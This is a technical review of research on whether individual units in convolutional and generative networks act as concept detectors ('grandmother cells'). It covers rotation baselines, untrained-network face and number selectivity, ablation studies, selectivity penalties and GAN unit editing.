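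Activations that cluster around an axis also need not share a meaning. Bird looked for meaning separately and reports several hand-picked "grandmother neurons", described as preliminary. One responds negatively to ships and aeroplanes and positively to frogs, horses, trucks and deer, and Bird interprets it as a detector for woodland as opposed to sky and water. Another may respond to eyes, and perhaps to car headlights because they resemble eyes. These interpretations are based on average responses to ten classes of photographs, and many others would fit the same averages. An axis that responds to most of the ten classes, whether positively or negatively, is also far from a grandmother cell in any of the senses that Bowers and his critics debated.

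If networks naturally represent information along the axes of single units, those that use these axes well might perform better. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 convolutional networks to sort small photographs into ten classes. At the same time, each network learned to make one of its layers either as similar as possible to the same layer of a reference network, unit by unit, or as different as possible. For every layer, the networks trained towards the reference classified more accurately than those trained away from it, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

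This result is compatible with the retraining control, in which rotation did almost no harm. Zhou and colleagues rotated a finished layer and passed it to a weighted sum that could cancel the rotation, while Srivastava and colleagues forced networks to learn with different units from the start, activation functions included. The later result is harder to interpret because the similarity measure depends on the layer's overall geometry as well as its axes. A network trained to be different could score as different by arranging its images badly, which would lower its accuracy whatever its axes were. A fairer comparison would keep the geometry fixed and vary only the axes.

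### Do separate networks settle on the same units?

Network dissection can only test axes against concepts that someone has labelled, but comparing networks with each other needs no labels. If the axes are arbitrary, two networks trained from different random weights should learn differently rotated versions of much the same space. If training favours particular axes, many units in one network should have a counterpart in the other, though not in the same position, because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary.

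Most standard measures of similarity between networks are designed to ignore rotation, so they can't detect such counterparts. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed one that can. It compares two units by correlating their responses to the same set of test images. When the networks have the same number of units, it pairs each unit in one network with a different unit in the other so that the average correlation is as high as possible.

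Networks of different sizes need a further step. Comparing every unit with its best partner in the other network gives wide layers inflated scores. Suppose network X has three units, network Y has three entirely different ones, and network Z has copies of all six. X and Y would each match Z perfectly, although they have nothing in common. Khosla and Williams instead treat matching as a delivery problem. Each of X's units sends out one-third of the total, and each of Z's units can accept only one-sixth. Half of what X sends therefore goes to units that don't match, and the score is 0.5 instead of 1.

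In general, for networks with *N* and *M* units, the score is the largest possible value of

Σ *P*ᵢⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ

where *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit *i* of one network and unit *j* of the other, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the share matched between them. The shares of each unit add up to 1/*N* in the first network and 1/*M* in the second.

Khosla and Williams then applied the same gradual rotation as Bau's group to the axes of one network and left the other unchanged. The score declined as the rotation increased, in both an early and a late layer. This happened for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for networks with different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on different sets of photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

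The effect is easiest to see in the first layer, where the weights can be displayed as small pictures. In an AlexNet with 64 first-layer filters, many of the pictures show clean edges at various angles. When Khosla and Williams mixed the filters with a random rotation, the edges nearly vanished. Edge filters appear in so many networks that finding them again is unsurprising, but the evidence that later layers have counterparts is new.

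These results concern whether axes recur across systems, while network dissection tests whether units match interpretable features. De Varda and colleagues distinguish these two properties, and an axis can have one without the other. Khosla and Williams note that most hidden units have no evident meaning. Two networks may therefore share a unit with no evident meaning, and sharing it does not make it any more of a grandmother cell.

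### Hearing networks and brains

Khosla and Williams also compared four networks trained on ImageNet, two convolutional and two using the newer transformer design, with three pathways of the human visual system. Only the ventral pathway is traditionally associated with recognising objects. The brain data came from scans of four participants who had each seen the same 1,000 photographs three times. These scans measure activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons.

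The usual method predicts each voxel from a weighted mixture of all of a layer's units, so the choice of axes doesn't matter. By that method, the networks scored about equally well and fitted all three pathways in much the same way. With units matched to voxels instead, all four networks fitted the ventral pathway best, and the convolutional networks fitted it better than the transformers did. This makes anatomical sense, but that doesn't prove the method measures the right thing.

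*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) expanded the comparison with brains, using several kinds of brain recordings and convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. The full study was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. It found that axes were consistent between people, between networks with different architectures and learned tasks, and between brain systems and networks that dealt with the same sense. In each case, the systems' own axes agreed better than randomly rotated ones.

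The 2026 study matched each unit or voxel in one system to its single best partner in the other, according to de Varda and colleagues, who reuse the procedure. Such matching favors wide layers, but this matters less here because rotating a layer doesn't change its width, so any advantage is present both before and after the rotation. The study also chose each partner using some of the stimuli and measured the correlation on others, which prevents lucky matches from inflating the score.

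Khosla and colleagues report that the shared axes let a brain represent the same things with fewer active neurons, reduce the wiring needed to the areas that read the code, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. The first two advantages are to be expected from a code that is at least partly localised. If a single neuron carries most of the information about faces, another area can read that information through a few connections, whereas after a random rotation it would need connections to nearly all the neurons.

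Evolution favouring neurons for things that matter to people, such as faces, places and food, can't fully explain the brain's axes. As Srivastava and colleagues observe, artificial networks also have units selective for such categories, without any information about their importance. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) looks for the cause in the task itself. The idea is that harder tasks have fewer good solutions, so systems that solve the same hard task tend to resemble each other. When activation functions act on each unit separately, the resemblance extends to single units. A theory of this kind would explain why the visual cortex and the early layers of networks both respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation, although nobody built these patterns into the networks.

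De Varda and colleagues tested 12 language models and found that each model's units matched those of other models only slightly better than random rotations did (an average correlation of 0.27 versus 0.25), and much less well than the best rotation the researchers could find. They therefore call the axes of language models "partially canonical". They also report that vision networks and sensory cortex come much closer to the best rotation.

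## Do untrained networks contain concept detectors too?

The rotation test can't show whether matches with concepts depend on training, because a randomly rotated layer is still a trained layer. Testing this requires a network with the same architecture but random weights. Such a network seems to match few of network dissection's concepts. Yet researchers modelling the brain have found units in untrained networks that respond more to faces, or to a certain number of dots, than to the other test images.

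### How a random unit can match a concept

A filter with random weights can detect red by accident. Suppose the weights of a first-layer filter happen to add up to 2 for red, −1 for green and −1 for blue. A plain red patch, with the values 1, 0 and 0, gives 2. A white patch gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and a green or blue one gives −1, which the network replaces with 0. Convolution applies the filter at every position, so it detects red anywhere in the image. *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled* (2020) notes more generally that a convolutional network's responses depend on its architecture as well as its training.

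Regularities in photographs can give an accidental match like this a more impressive label. Skies are mostly blue and smooth, so a random filter that prefers blue will overlap with the regions outlined as "sky", which Broden counts as an object. Each unit could also match any of 1,197 labels by luck. A rotated layer has just as many chances, but each of its axes mixes all the trained units, so its remaining matches may come from luck or from what the network learned in training. In a network with random weights, any match must come from the architecture, the images or luck.

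### The untrained AlexNet

Bau and colleagues (2017) and Zhou and colleagues (2018) both dissected an AlexNet with random weights. Both studies show the number of unique detectors in this network, and their categories, only as a bar in a chart. Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), reprints the charts without adding numerical values.

One chart in the thesis compares the last convolutional layer of four AlexNets trained with labels, nine self-supervised ones and an untrained one. The bars seem to run from most unique detectors to fewest, with the untrained network last. MIT CSAIL's online lists fit this reading, since the networks that learned from sound, from moving and from the camera's motion appear in that order and have 21, 16 and 13 unique detectors. If this order holds throughout, the untrained network detects at most 13 concepts, while a scene-trained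 AlexNet can detect more than 60. Rotating a scene-trained layer leaves about a dozen, so random mixtures of trained units may do little better than random weights.

Most of the untrained network's matches are probably colours and textures, because object and part detectors appear in this layer only after thousands of training iterations.

This is decent evidence that most of AlexNet's detectors depend on training, but the studies list only one untrained network, so we can't tell how much the count varies between sets of random weights. They also list no untrained version of the larger architectures. ResNet's last layer is much wider than AlexNet's, which gives it more chances to match a concept by luck, so luck could explain some of its lead in unique detectors. Dissecting an untrained ResNet would be an easy way to settle this.

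### Face-selective responses without training

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek, Song and colleagues investigated whether a brain could have face cells before seeing any faces. They gave AlexNet's convolutional layers random weights and showed the network 200 greyscale pictures each of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. The categories were similar in brightness, contrast, and object size and position.

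The study treated every position in an activation map as a separate unit. The last convolutional layer has 256 maps of 13 by 13 values, so it has 43,264 units by this count, but only 256 by network dissection's. A position was face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories (*p* < 0.001, with no correction for the number of positions tested). Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 positions in this layer met the criterion, or 0.58 percent. The share was only 0.008 percent in the first layer and rose with depth, so stacking layers increases the share of face-selective positions even without training.

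Chance can't explain the 250 positions. If a position responded to all the categories alike, it would pass the comparison with any one of them about once in 2,000 times. That would give about 22 positions, and a position has to pass all the comparisons to count. But the preference can be slight. With 200 pictures per category, a position can pass even if a random face activates it more strongly than a random chair only 60 percent of the time, whereas a grandmother unit would have to respond more strongly to the face every time.

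Baek and colleagues also found similar numbers of face-selective positions when they varied the spread of the random weights from 5 to 200 percent of the usual value. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because their statistical test depends only on the order of the activations. Halving every weight shrinks all of a layer's activations by the same factor, apart from the small effect of the bias terms (constants added to each sum), so their order barely changes.

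The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell faces from other pictures using the positions' responses. It beat chance with one face-selective position, and with 465 of them it did nearly as well as with all 43,264 positions. However, it did about equally well with positions that preferred hands, horns, flowers or chairs. So information about faces is not confined to the face-selective positions, and a classifier could detect faces without them. It is also not very surprising that a trained classifier can use random features. Baek and colleagues cite earlier work in which one layer of random filters supported the classification of photographs about as well as a fine-tuned network did.

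### Is it really about faces?

Simple differences in brightness or contrast are unlikely to be the cause, because the researchers controlled for them. The positions also preferred faces in four new sets of pictures, some of them in colour. They responded less to scrambled faces, but this is weak evidence because scrambled faces seem to have been among the categories used to select the positions. "Texform" faces, which keep a face's texture but not its overall arrangement, are a better control. The positions responded to them less than to real faces and no more than to other objects.

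That leaves the coarse layout of a face, which fits Baek and colleagues' own explanation. They suggest that faces have a simple configuration, so the activations they produce cluster together even in a random network. They tested ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs and found selective positions for only 39, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Classes whose activations clustered more tightly tended to have more selective positions (a correlation of 0.59).

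The ImageNet result is the best evidence on natural images. Untrained networks still show some selectivity on ordinary photographs, but none for about 96 percent of the classes. They seem to respond selectively to faces and gazanias because these images have simple layouts, not because the networks have any general ability to form categories.

Networks trained on ImageNet with an added class of faces had fewer face-selective positions than untrained networks, but those positions were more selective and detected faces better. Training on images without recognisable faces reduced both the number of face-selective positions and their selectivity. Ordinary ImageNet training, which includes pictures with faces but has no "face" label, also made the positions less selective on average than in untrained networks.

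### Number-selective responses

The research on number began with a trained network. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network with eight convolutional layers to classify the objects in ImageNet. They then showed it 336 pictures, each with 1 to 30 dots or other shapes. A third had dots of about the same average size, a third had dots with a constant total area and density, and a third had various shapes inside an outline of constant area.

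Their last convolutional layer had 37,632 positions, which they too counted separately. They called a position number-selective if the number of items affected its response (*p* < 0.01) and the type of picture had no significant effect, alone or in combination with number. They found 3,601 such positions, or 9.6 percent of the total. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it, much like neurons in monkeys. A small extra network trained on these responses was 81 percent accurate at telling whether two new pictures had the same number of items, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

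In 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported number-selective responses in an untrained network, which let the network compare quantities. According to a summary by KAIST, their university in South Korea, this selectivity comes from combining units whose activity rises with number and units whose activity falls. For example, suppose one unit's activity is 4√*n* for *n* dots and another's is 16 − *n*. A later unit that adds the two and subtracts 16 outputs 3 for one dot, 4 for four dots, 3 for nine and 0 for sixteen. It responds most strongly to four dots, although neither of its inputs does.

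Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, had already used an untrained network to challenge the original finding. They took the architecture that Nasr and colleagues had used, gave it random weights, and showed it the same kind of pictures. In this untrained network, 12.8 percent of positions were number-selective, compared with 9.6 percent in the trained one. Nasr and colleagues had used seven pictures for each combination of number and picture type. When Zhang and Wu used 20, the trained network's share fell to about 2 percent, and with 80 it fell to zero. The untrained network's share also fell rapidly.

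Zhang and Wu blame the original result on testing tens of thousands of positions with too few pictures. They are right that the result doesn't hold up, but chance alone is not the reason. Positions that responded to nothing in particular would pass about 1 percent of the time, not 9.6 percent, however many pictures were used. The fall to zero must come from the other half of the criterion, which requires that the type of picture have *no* significant effect. A position can meet this requirement when there are too few pictures to detect the effect, then fail when there are enough. The positions probably respond to both number and the look of the dots.

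The geometry of the pictures makes this likely. If *n* dots share a constant total area *A*, their combined edge length is 2√(π*An*), so going from 4 dots to 16 doubles it. If the dots stay the same size instead, it quadruples. A position that only added up edges would therefore respond to number in both sets, but not in the same way. Studies of people have the same problem. *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* (Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues, 2020) notes that some researchers think people judge number from quantities such as area and density, which usually vary with it.

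Positions in a trained network can pass the stricter test. When Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to name the number of items, about 60 percent of its positions were still number-selective with 100 pictures per combination, as long as the test pictures were the same kind as the training pictures.

Training on objects may still change how a network responds to number. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021) compares the network of Nasr and colleagues before and after training. Before training, the preferred numbers were skewed towards the extremes, with a third of the number-selective positions preferring an empty picture, and average responses were more variable. The response of a position that prefers an extreme may simply rise or fall with the amount of stuff in the picture. However, the trained network's preferences were also lopsided, with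 54 percent of its number-selective positions preferring one or two items in the 2019 study.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

An untrained AlexNet can have hundreds of face-selective positions but few concept detectors because the two are identified by different tests. Baek and colleagues tested for a reliable difference between average responses, using pictures that each showed a single object from one of a handful of categories. Network dissection tests whether a unit's strongest activations coincide with a concept's outlines in cluttered photographs, where nearly anything else could also activate the unit strongly.

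A rough calculation shows how much the two tests differ. Suppose that a unit's preference for faces is barely significant, that the preference holds everywhere in natural photographs, that faces cover 2 percent of the image area, and that activations follow bell curves of equal width. About 5 percent of the unit's strongest activations would then fall on faces, compared with 2 percent by chance, but the IoU would be only 0.01, a quarter of the cut-off. To reach 0.04, the unit's average response to faces would have to exceed its average response to everything else by about one standard deviation, nearly three times the smallest preference needed to pass Baek and colleagues' test.

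The assumption that the preference holds everywhere is generous, because Baek and colleagues found that positions with the same filter can differ in what they prefer. They also found that no particular filters produced most of the face-selective positions. There were 250 such positions and 256 maps, or about one per map on average. Single positions did tolerate some changes in a face's location and size. But network dissection scores all 169 positions of a map together, so an untrained filter that prefers faces at one position is not a face detector by its standard.

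### What a complete baseline would include

Random weights remove the effects of training, but they also change other properties, such as sparsity, or how seldom units are active. A sum with random weights is positive about half the time, so an untrained unit tends to be active at about half of all positions. Many trained units are inactive at most positions. Sparse layers pass on only their strongest responses, which could make later units more specific even if the network had learned nothing about concepts. To test this, one could keep the random weights and subtract a constant from each unit's sum, chosen so that the unit is active as rarely as a trained one.

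Shuffling can mean several things, and each tests something different. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) shuffled the network's weights in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, an earlier version of the face study. This keeps the weights' values but destroys their arrangement. One could also pair each photograph's activation maps with another photograph's outlines, to measure how often units match one of 1,197 labels by chance. Or one could train a network on photographs with randomly reassigned class labels. The network would still learn from real images, but it couldn't learn what the members of a class have in common.

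| Baseline | What it keeps | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | Everything the layer learned | Bau and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |
| Random weights | The architecture | Bau and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues; Baek and colleagues (faces); Zhang and Wu (number) |
| Shuffled weights | The architecture and the values of the weights | Song and colleagues (faces) |
| Shuffled responses | The activations, but not which picture caused them | Baek and colleagues, for positions already selected |
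| Shuffled concept outlines | The activations and the size of each concept | None of these studies |
| Shuffled training labels | Training on real photographs | None of these studies |
| Random weights with matched sparsity | The architecture and how often units are active | None of these studies |

Zhou and colleagues mention that convolutional networks can learn randomly assigned labels, but they did not dissect a network trained that way. The self-supervised networks are a partial substitute, because they too learned from real images without being told any categories. They seem to have more unique detectors than the untrained network, so exposure to photographs probably accounts for some of the detectors, mostly those for textures, while training on labels probably accounts for most of the object detectors.

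## Does the network use its concept detectors?

A unit can detect lamps well and still contribute nothing to the network's answers. Later layers may give its output almost no weight, or get the same information from other units. Network dissection can't detect either case, because it doesn't measure the network's output. To find out whether a network relies on a unit, researchers remove the unit, which is called ablation, and look at what the network then gets wrong. The first large ablation study concluded that highly selective units matter no more than others. Later studies looked at individual classes and found that networks do rely on their detectors, mostly on small groups of them.

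### What ablation can show

Researchers usually ablate a unit by setting its output to zero. For a lamp unit, zero is roughly what later layers receive from a picture without lamps, so the ablation removes the unit's evidence of lamps and changes little else. Fixing the unit at its average activation would instead give later layers weak evidence of a lamp in every picture. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that setting units to zero reduced accuracy less.

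A harmless ablation is hard to interpret because other units may duplicate the missing one. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units singly and in pairs from a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Removing one of the 20 units in its first hidden layer cut accuracy by 44.5 points, while removing another cut it by 1.4. Removing some pairs did more harm than the two single removals combined. In one case, the network still recognised more than half of the 6s after losing either unit but failed on them after losing both. Single ablations would not have shown that those 6s depended on either unit.

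Damaged networks can also recover. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one of the two most important layers of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and then retrained the network. After one pass through the training images, it was within one percentage point of its original top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among its five highest-scoring classes. The ablation experiments below involve no retraining, so they show what a trained network relies on. It might need much less if it were retrained.

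### Class-selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested whether units that favour one class are more important than units that don't. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

(*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

where *m* is its average activation for the class that activates it most, and *r* is its average activation for all other classes. For convolutional units, they first averaged each activation map into one number. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. The score is 0 if a unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

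The study measured how selective each unit was in a fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10's ten classes, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet's 1,000. It then removed each unit in turn and measured how much worse the network did over the whole test set. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ResNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others.

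Further work by Morcos and colleagues suggested that networks that rely heavily on single units do worse on new images. They trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As they removed units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

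*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a DeepMind post by Morcos and Barrett (2018), summarised the main result as "cat neurons" being no more important than confusing ones. This goes further than the experiments, which measured selectivity for the classes a network learns to name. The researchers acknowledged that units selective for other features might behave differently. Most concept detectors are selective for such features, since a scene network has no "lamp" class.

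Averaging over the whole test set is a more serious problem. If a network depended completely on a perfect grandmother unit for one ImageNet class, removing the unit would make the network fail on every image of that class, but overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 points, so the unit would look unimportant. This problem is smaller for the two networks with ten classes, where losing a class can lower accuracy by about 10 points. Many highly selective units in the digit network did almost no damage when removed, and averaging can't explain that, although duplicate units could.

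### Losing the bed unit

Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun, David Bau and Antonio Torralba replied a few months later in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They removed units one at a time from networks trained on ImageNet or on 365 kinds of scene, and measured both overall accuracy and the accuracy for each class.

One conv5 unit in a scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points for the class "waterfall", and the network also did worse on fountains and hot springs.

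These losses barely show in overall accuracy because each class has the same number of test photographs, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. A loss of 50 points on waterfalls adds only 50/365, or 0.14 points, to that average. A few other classes also improve slightly when a unit is removed, which cancels part of the loss. Removing any single conv5 unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half of the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

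Some of those worst-class losses will be luck, since each is the largest among 365 classes. Suppose that removing a unit changes whether the network is right about 10 of a class's 200 test photographs, with gains and losses equally likely. A typical class's accuracy would shift by about 1.6 percentage points, but the unluckiest of the 365 would lose about 5. Luck can't easily explain a loss of 23 or 50 points, and it wouldn't explain why the classes that lose the most accuracy are the ones where one would expect to find a bed or a waterfall.

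The researchers also checked whether removing a random direction in the layer would do as much damage as removing a unit. They rotated the layer's activations randomly, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. In both AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, removing a unit did clearly more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction did, but the difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

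This comparison is fair because every complete set of perpendicular axes divides up the same total of squared activations, so random directions carry as much activity on average as units do. Removing a random direction still barely changes any one unit. For example, if a lamp unit's activation is 100 and the other 255 units' activations are each about 10, removing a random direction typically changes the lamp unit's activation by less than 1. Removing units does more harm to particular classes because the units' activity is concentrated on those classes. The earlier rotation test showed that units match concepts better than random directions do, and this test shows that the difference affects the network's answers.

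The two studies are compatible. In the scene-trained AlexNet, removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the worst-hit class. A unit's best IoU with a concept also predicted damage to its worst-hit class, though less strongly. A simple classifier trained on the concept scores of units in three networks correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 38.7 percent of the units in two others. Random guessing would be correct about 0.3 percent of the time if the worst-hit classes were spread evenly.

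Experiments with dropout also link detection to use. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* describes a version of AlexNet trained with dropout in conv5, which normally has none, applied to half of the units at a time. This network had far fewer interpretable units in that layer, and removing any one of them did much less harm to the class it affected most. Accuracy was only 2 points lower. So training normally concentrates information in single units, but a network can learn to spread it out.

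A scene network has no output for beds, so these ablations measure how much worse it becomes at recognizing bedrooms and youth hostels. They can't establish that the network no longer represents beds, since other units in the layer may still do so.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

Even the class most affected by removing a unit seldom depends on that unit alone. When the researchers removed the five conv5 units that mattered most to a scene, accuracy for that scene fell by about 28 points on average. Removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40 points, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

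Bau and colleagues studied such groups more closely in 2020, using the scene-trained VGG-16 that contains the airplane unit. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt recognition of a given scene. For "ski resort", the top four units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed whole groups of units and tested how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, and how well it could name the right scene out of 365. The first test weighted the two categories equally, so guessing gives 50 percent.

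| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | Which of 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The intact network recognizes ski resorts with accuracy 31.4 percentage points above chance. Removing the top four units cuts that advantage to 14 points, so fewer than 1 percent of the layer's units accounted for more than half of it. Removing the top 20 eliminates almost all of it, while keeping only those 20 preserves 88 percent. Bau's group ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on separate ones, so the ranking wasn't simply fitted to the test images.

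The ski resort result also holds on average across the 365 scenes. Removing a scene's top 20 units lowered average accuracy on the two-way test to 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

These results show that the network relies on a few percent of the layer's units to recognize each scene, rather than on a single grandmother unit or on all 512 units equally. If each scene had its own grandmother unit, removing that unit would destroy recognition of the scene and removing the next 19 would change nothing. Removing 20 units would take away about 4 percent of the evidence if every scene depended equally on all 512.

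Different scenes must also share these units. The top-20 lists for 365 scenes have 7,300 places in total, but the layer has only 512 units, so the average unit is in the top 20 for about 14 scenes. The accuracy figures fit this. Removing the ski-resort units lowered accuracy over all scenes by 0.7 points, but a single scene can account for at most 1/365 of the total, or 0.27 points, so more than half of the loss came from other scenes. The loss was small presumably because most of those scenes lost only one or two of their own top 20 units.

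Sharing may also explain why some units match concepts better than others. Bau and colleagues found that the units with the highest IoU ranked among the four most important for many scenes, while units important to one scene or none matched concepts less well. Snow and trees help to identify many scenes, and people have names for them. A unit that helps to identify only ski resorts might respond to a mixture of features that has no label in Broden or its successor.

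The 77.7 percent figure needs some caution because the two-way test is fairly easy. A snow unit alone could separate ski resorts from bedrooms, offices and beaches, and scenes like these make up far more of the comparison than other snowy places do. With only 20 units left, the network almost always fails to name the right scene out of 365. Those units are enough to tell a ski resort from most other scenes, but the network needs many more to identify the other scenes.

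An attack on the network's input gave similar results without removing any units. Bau and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas became active where there were no such objects. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activity changed most were those most important for classifying the original scene or the false one. This is weaker evidence than ablation, since an attack can only succeed by changing something the output depends on, but it confirms that the ranking of units was sensible.

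Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed much larger groups of units. They trained an AlexNet without labels to represent every photograph differently from every other, then added a classifier for ImageNet's classes. They identified the units throughout the network that responded selectively to faces, scenes, bodies or written words, and removed one group at a time.

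Removing the face units reduced accuracy most for several breeds of dog and for classes whose photographs often include people, such as "seat belt" and "cradle". The ten most affected classes lost an average of 53.2 points of top-5 accuracy. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on the same ten classes by 2.4 points. Removing randomly chosen groups of the same size did not affect particular classes in this selective way. Prince and colleagues also found that the more strongly a class normally activated a group, the more accuracy it lost when the group was removed (the average correlation between activation and the change in accuracy was −0.57).

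Konorski predicted that damage to a field of gnostic neurons would destroy recognition of one category. This result is similar, except that the damage also affected recognition of other things that looked somewhat like a face. The four groups were also fairly large, and in one layer, fc6, they together made up more than a third of the units.

### Training a network to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that ablation can't establish whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. It removes a unit from a network whose other weights developed on the assumption that the unit would be there. So they changed the training instead. Networks normally learn by reducing a measure of error, and Leavitt and Morcos had theirs reduce

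error − α × (average class selectivity)

Training reduces selectivity when α is negative, because selectivity then adds to the total loss, and increases it when α is positive. They excluded the output layer because its units have to be selective.

An 18-layer ResNet trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57 percent. When a moderate penalty reduced selectivity to 0.22, accuracy rose to 53.60 percent. At a selectivity of 0.12, the network was about as accurate as the normally trained one, and accuracy suffered increasingly only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. Even small increases in selectivity reduced accuracy, and the strongest push toward higher selectivity reduced it to about 25 percent.

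Other networks did not improve with lower selectivity, but they lost little accuracy even without most of it. A 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2 percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. A network similar to VGG-16 lost half a point when its selectivity fell by a factor of 5.

A network could avoid the penalty by rotating its selectivity from single units into mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the set of perpendicular axes with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, the best axes they found also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved into mixtures. In those last two layers, the best axes stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty, so the network seems to have kept directions there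 that favour single classes while its units became less selective.

This is strong evidence that convolutional networks don't need units selective for their output classes, but much weaker evidence that they don't need concept detectors. Suppose a unit in a scene network detects trees perfectly, and trees are equally common in 183 of the 365 scenes and absent from the rest. If the unit's average activation is 4 for scenes with trees and 0 for the others, then *m* is 4 and *r* is 2, so its class selectivity is only 0.33. A network could lower its average selectivity considerably by relying more on units like this. Dissecting one of the low-selectivity networks would show whether its concept detectors had disappeared too.

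Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, investigated why training produces class-selective units if they are unnecessary. They followed a 50-layer ResNet as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first pass through the training images. It then fell within a few passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

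When Ranadive and colleagues strongly penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training, the network learned much less well, but when they began after the first pass through the training data, it did about as well as normal. They suggest that selective units in these layers are left over from a crude shortcut, in which the untrained network passes simple class signals almost directly to the output. Their evidence is that early and late layers represent images similarly at that stage, which suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove there is one.

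Their ablations also help reconcile the earlier results. Removing the most selective units did less harm than removing random ones in the early and middle layers of the finished network, but more harm in the last group of layers. The bed unit and the ski-resort units are both in the last convolutional layer of their networks, where one would expect selective units to matter most.

### Removing trees from generated pictures

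Networks that generate pictures allow a more direct test, because the concept can appear in their output. If a unit stands for trees, switching it off should remove trees from the picture, and switching it on should add them.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested this on a generative adversarial network trained on photographs of churches. In one layer, they ranked the 512 units by their IoU with the trees in the generated pictures and switched off the top 20. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent. The buildings stayed the same, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. The tree units therefore help produce the trees, but nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must contribute too.

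A high IoU doesn't guarantee that a unit has any effect on the picture, so an earlier study chose units by their effects. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, defined the average causal effect of a group of units on an object as

(average area of the object with the units forced on) − (average area with the units forced off)

There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, far too many to try. The researchers instead gave each unit a number between 0 and 1 that controlled how far they forced it. They adjusted all the numbers together to make the effect as large as possible, with a penalty that kept most of them low.

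In a network that generates conference rooms, switching off 20 units chosen this way removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which object the units matched. Switching off the units for tables or chairs made those objects smaller or sparser but rarely removed them. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network treats chairs as essential to a conference room and people as optional. Chairs could also have remained because the network had other chair units that were still on. In the same study, a network that generates living rooms had 65 units in one layer that matched sofas, so switching off 20 would leave 45. Counting the chair units in the conference-room network and switching them all off would help to distinguish the two explanations.

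Some units only made the generated pictures worse. The researchers picked out 20 that were active where pictures had obvious flaws, and switched them off. A standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4 percent of the time. Training had evidently not removed every harmful unit, so a unit is not necessarily useful just because training produced it.

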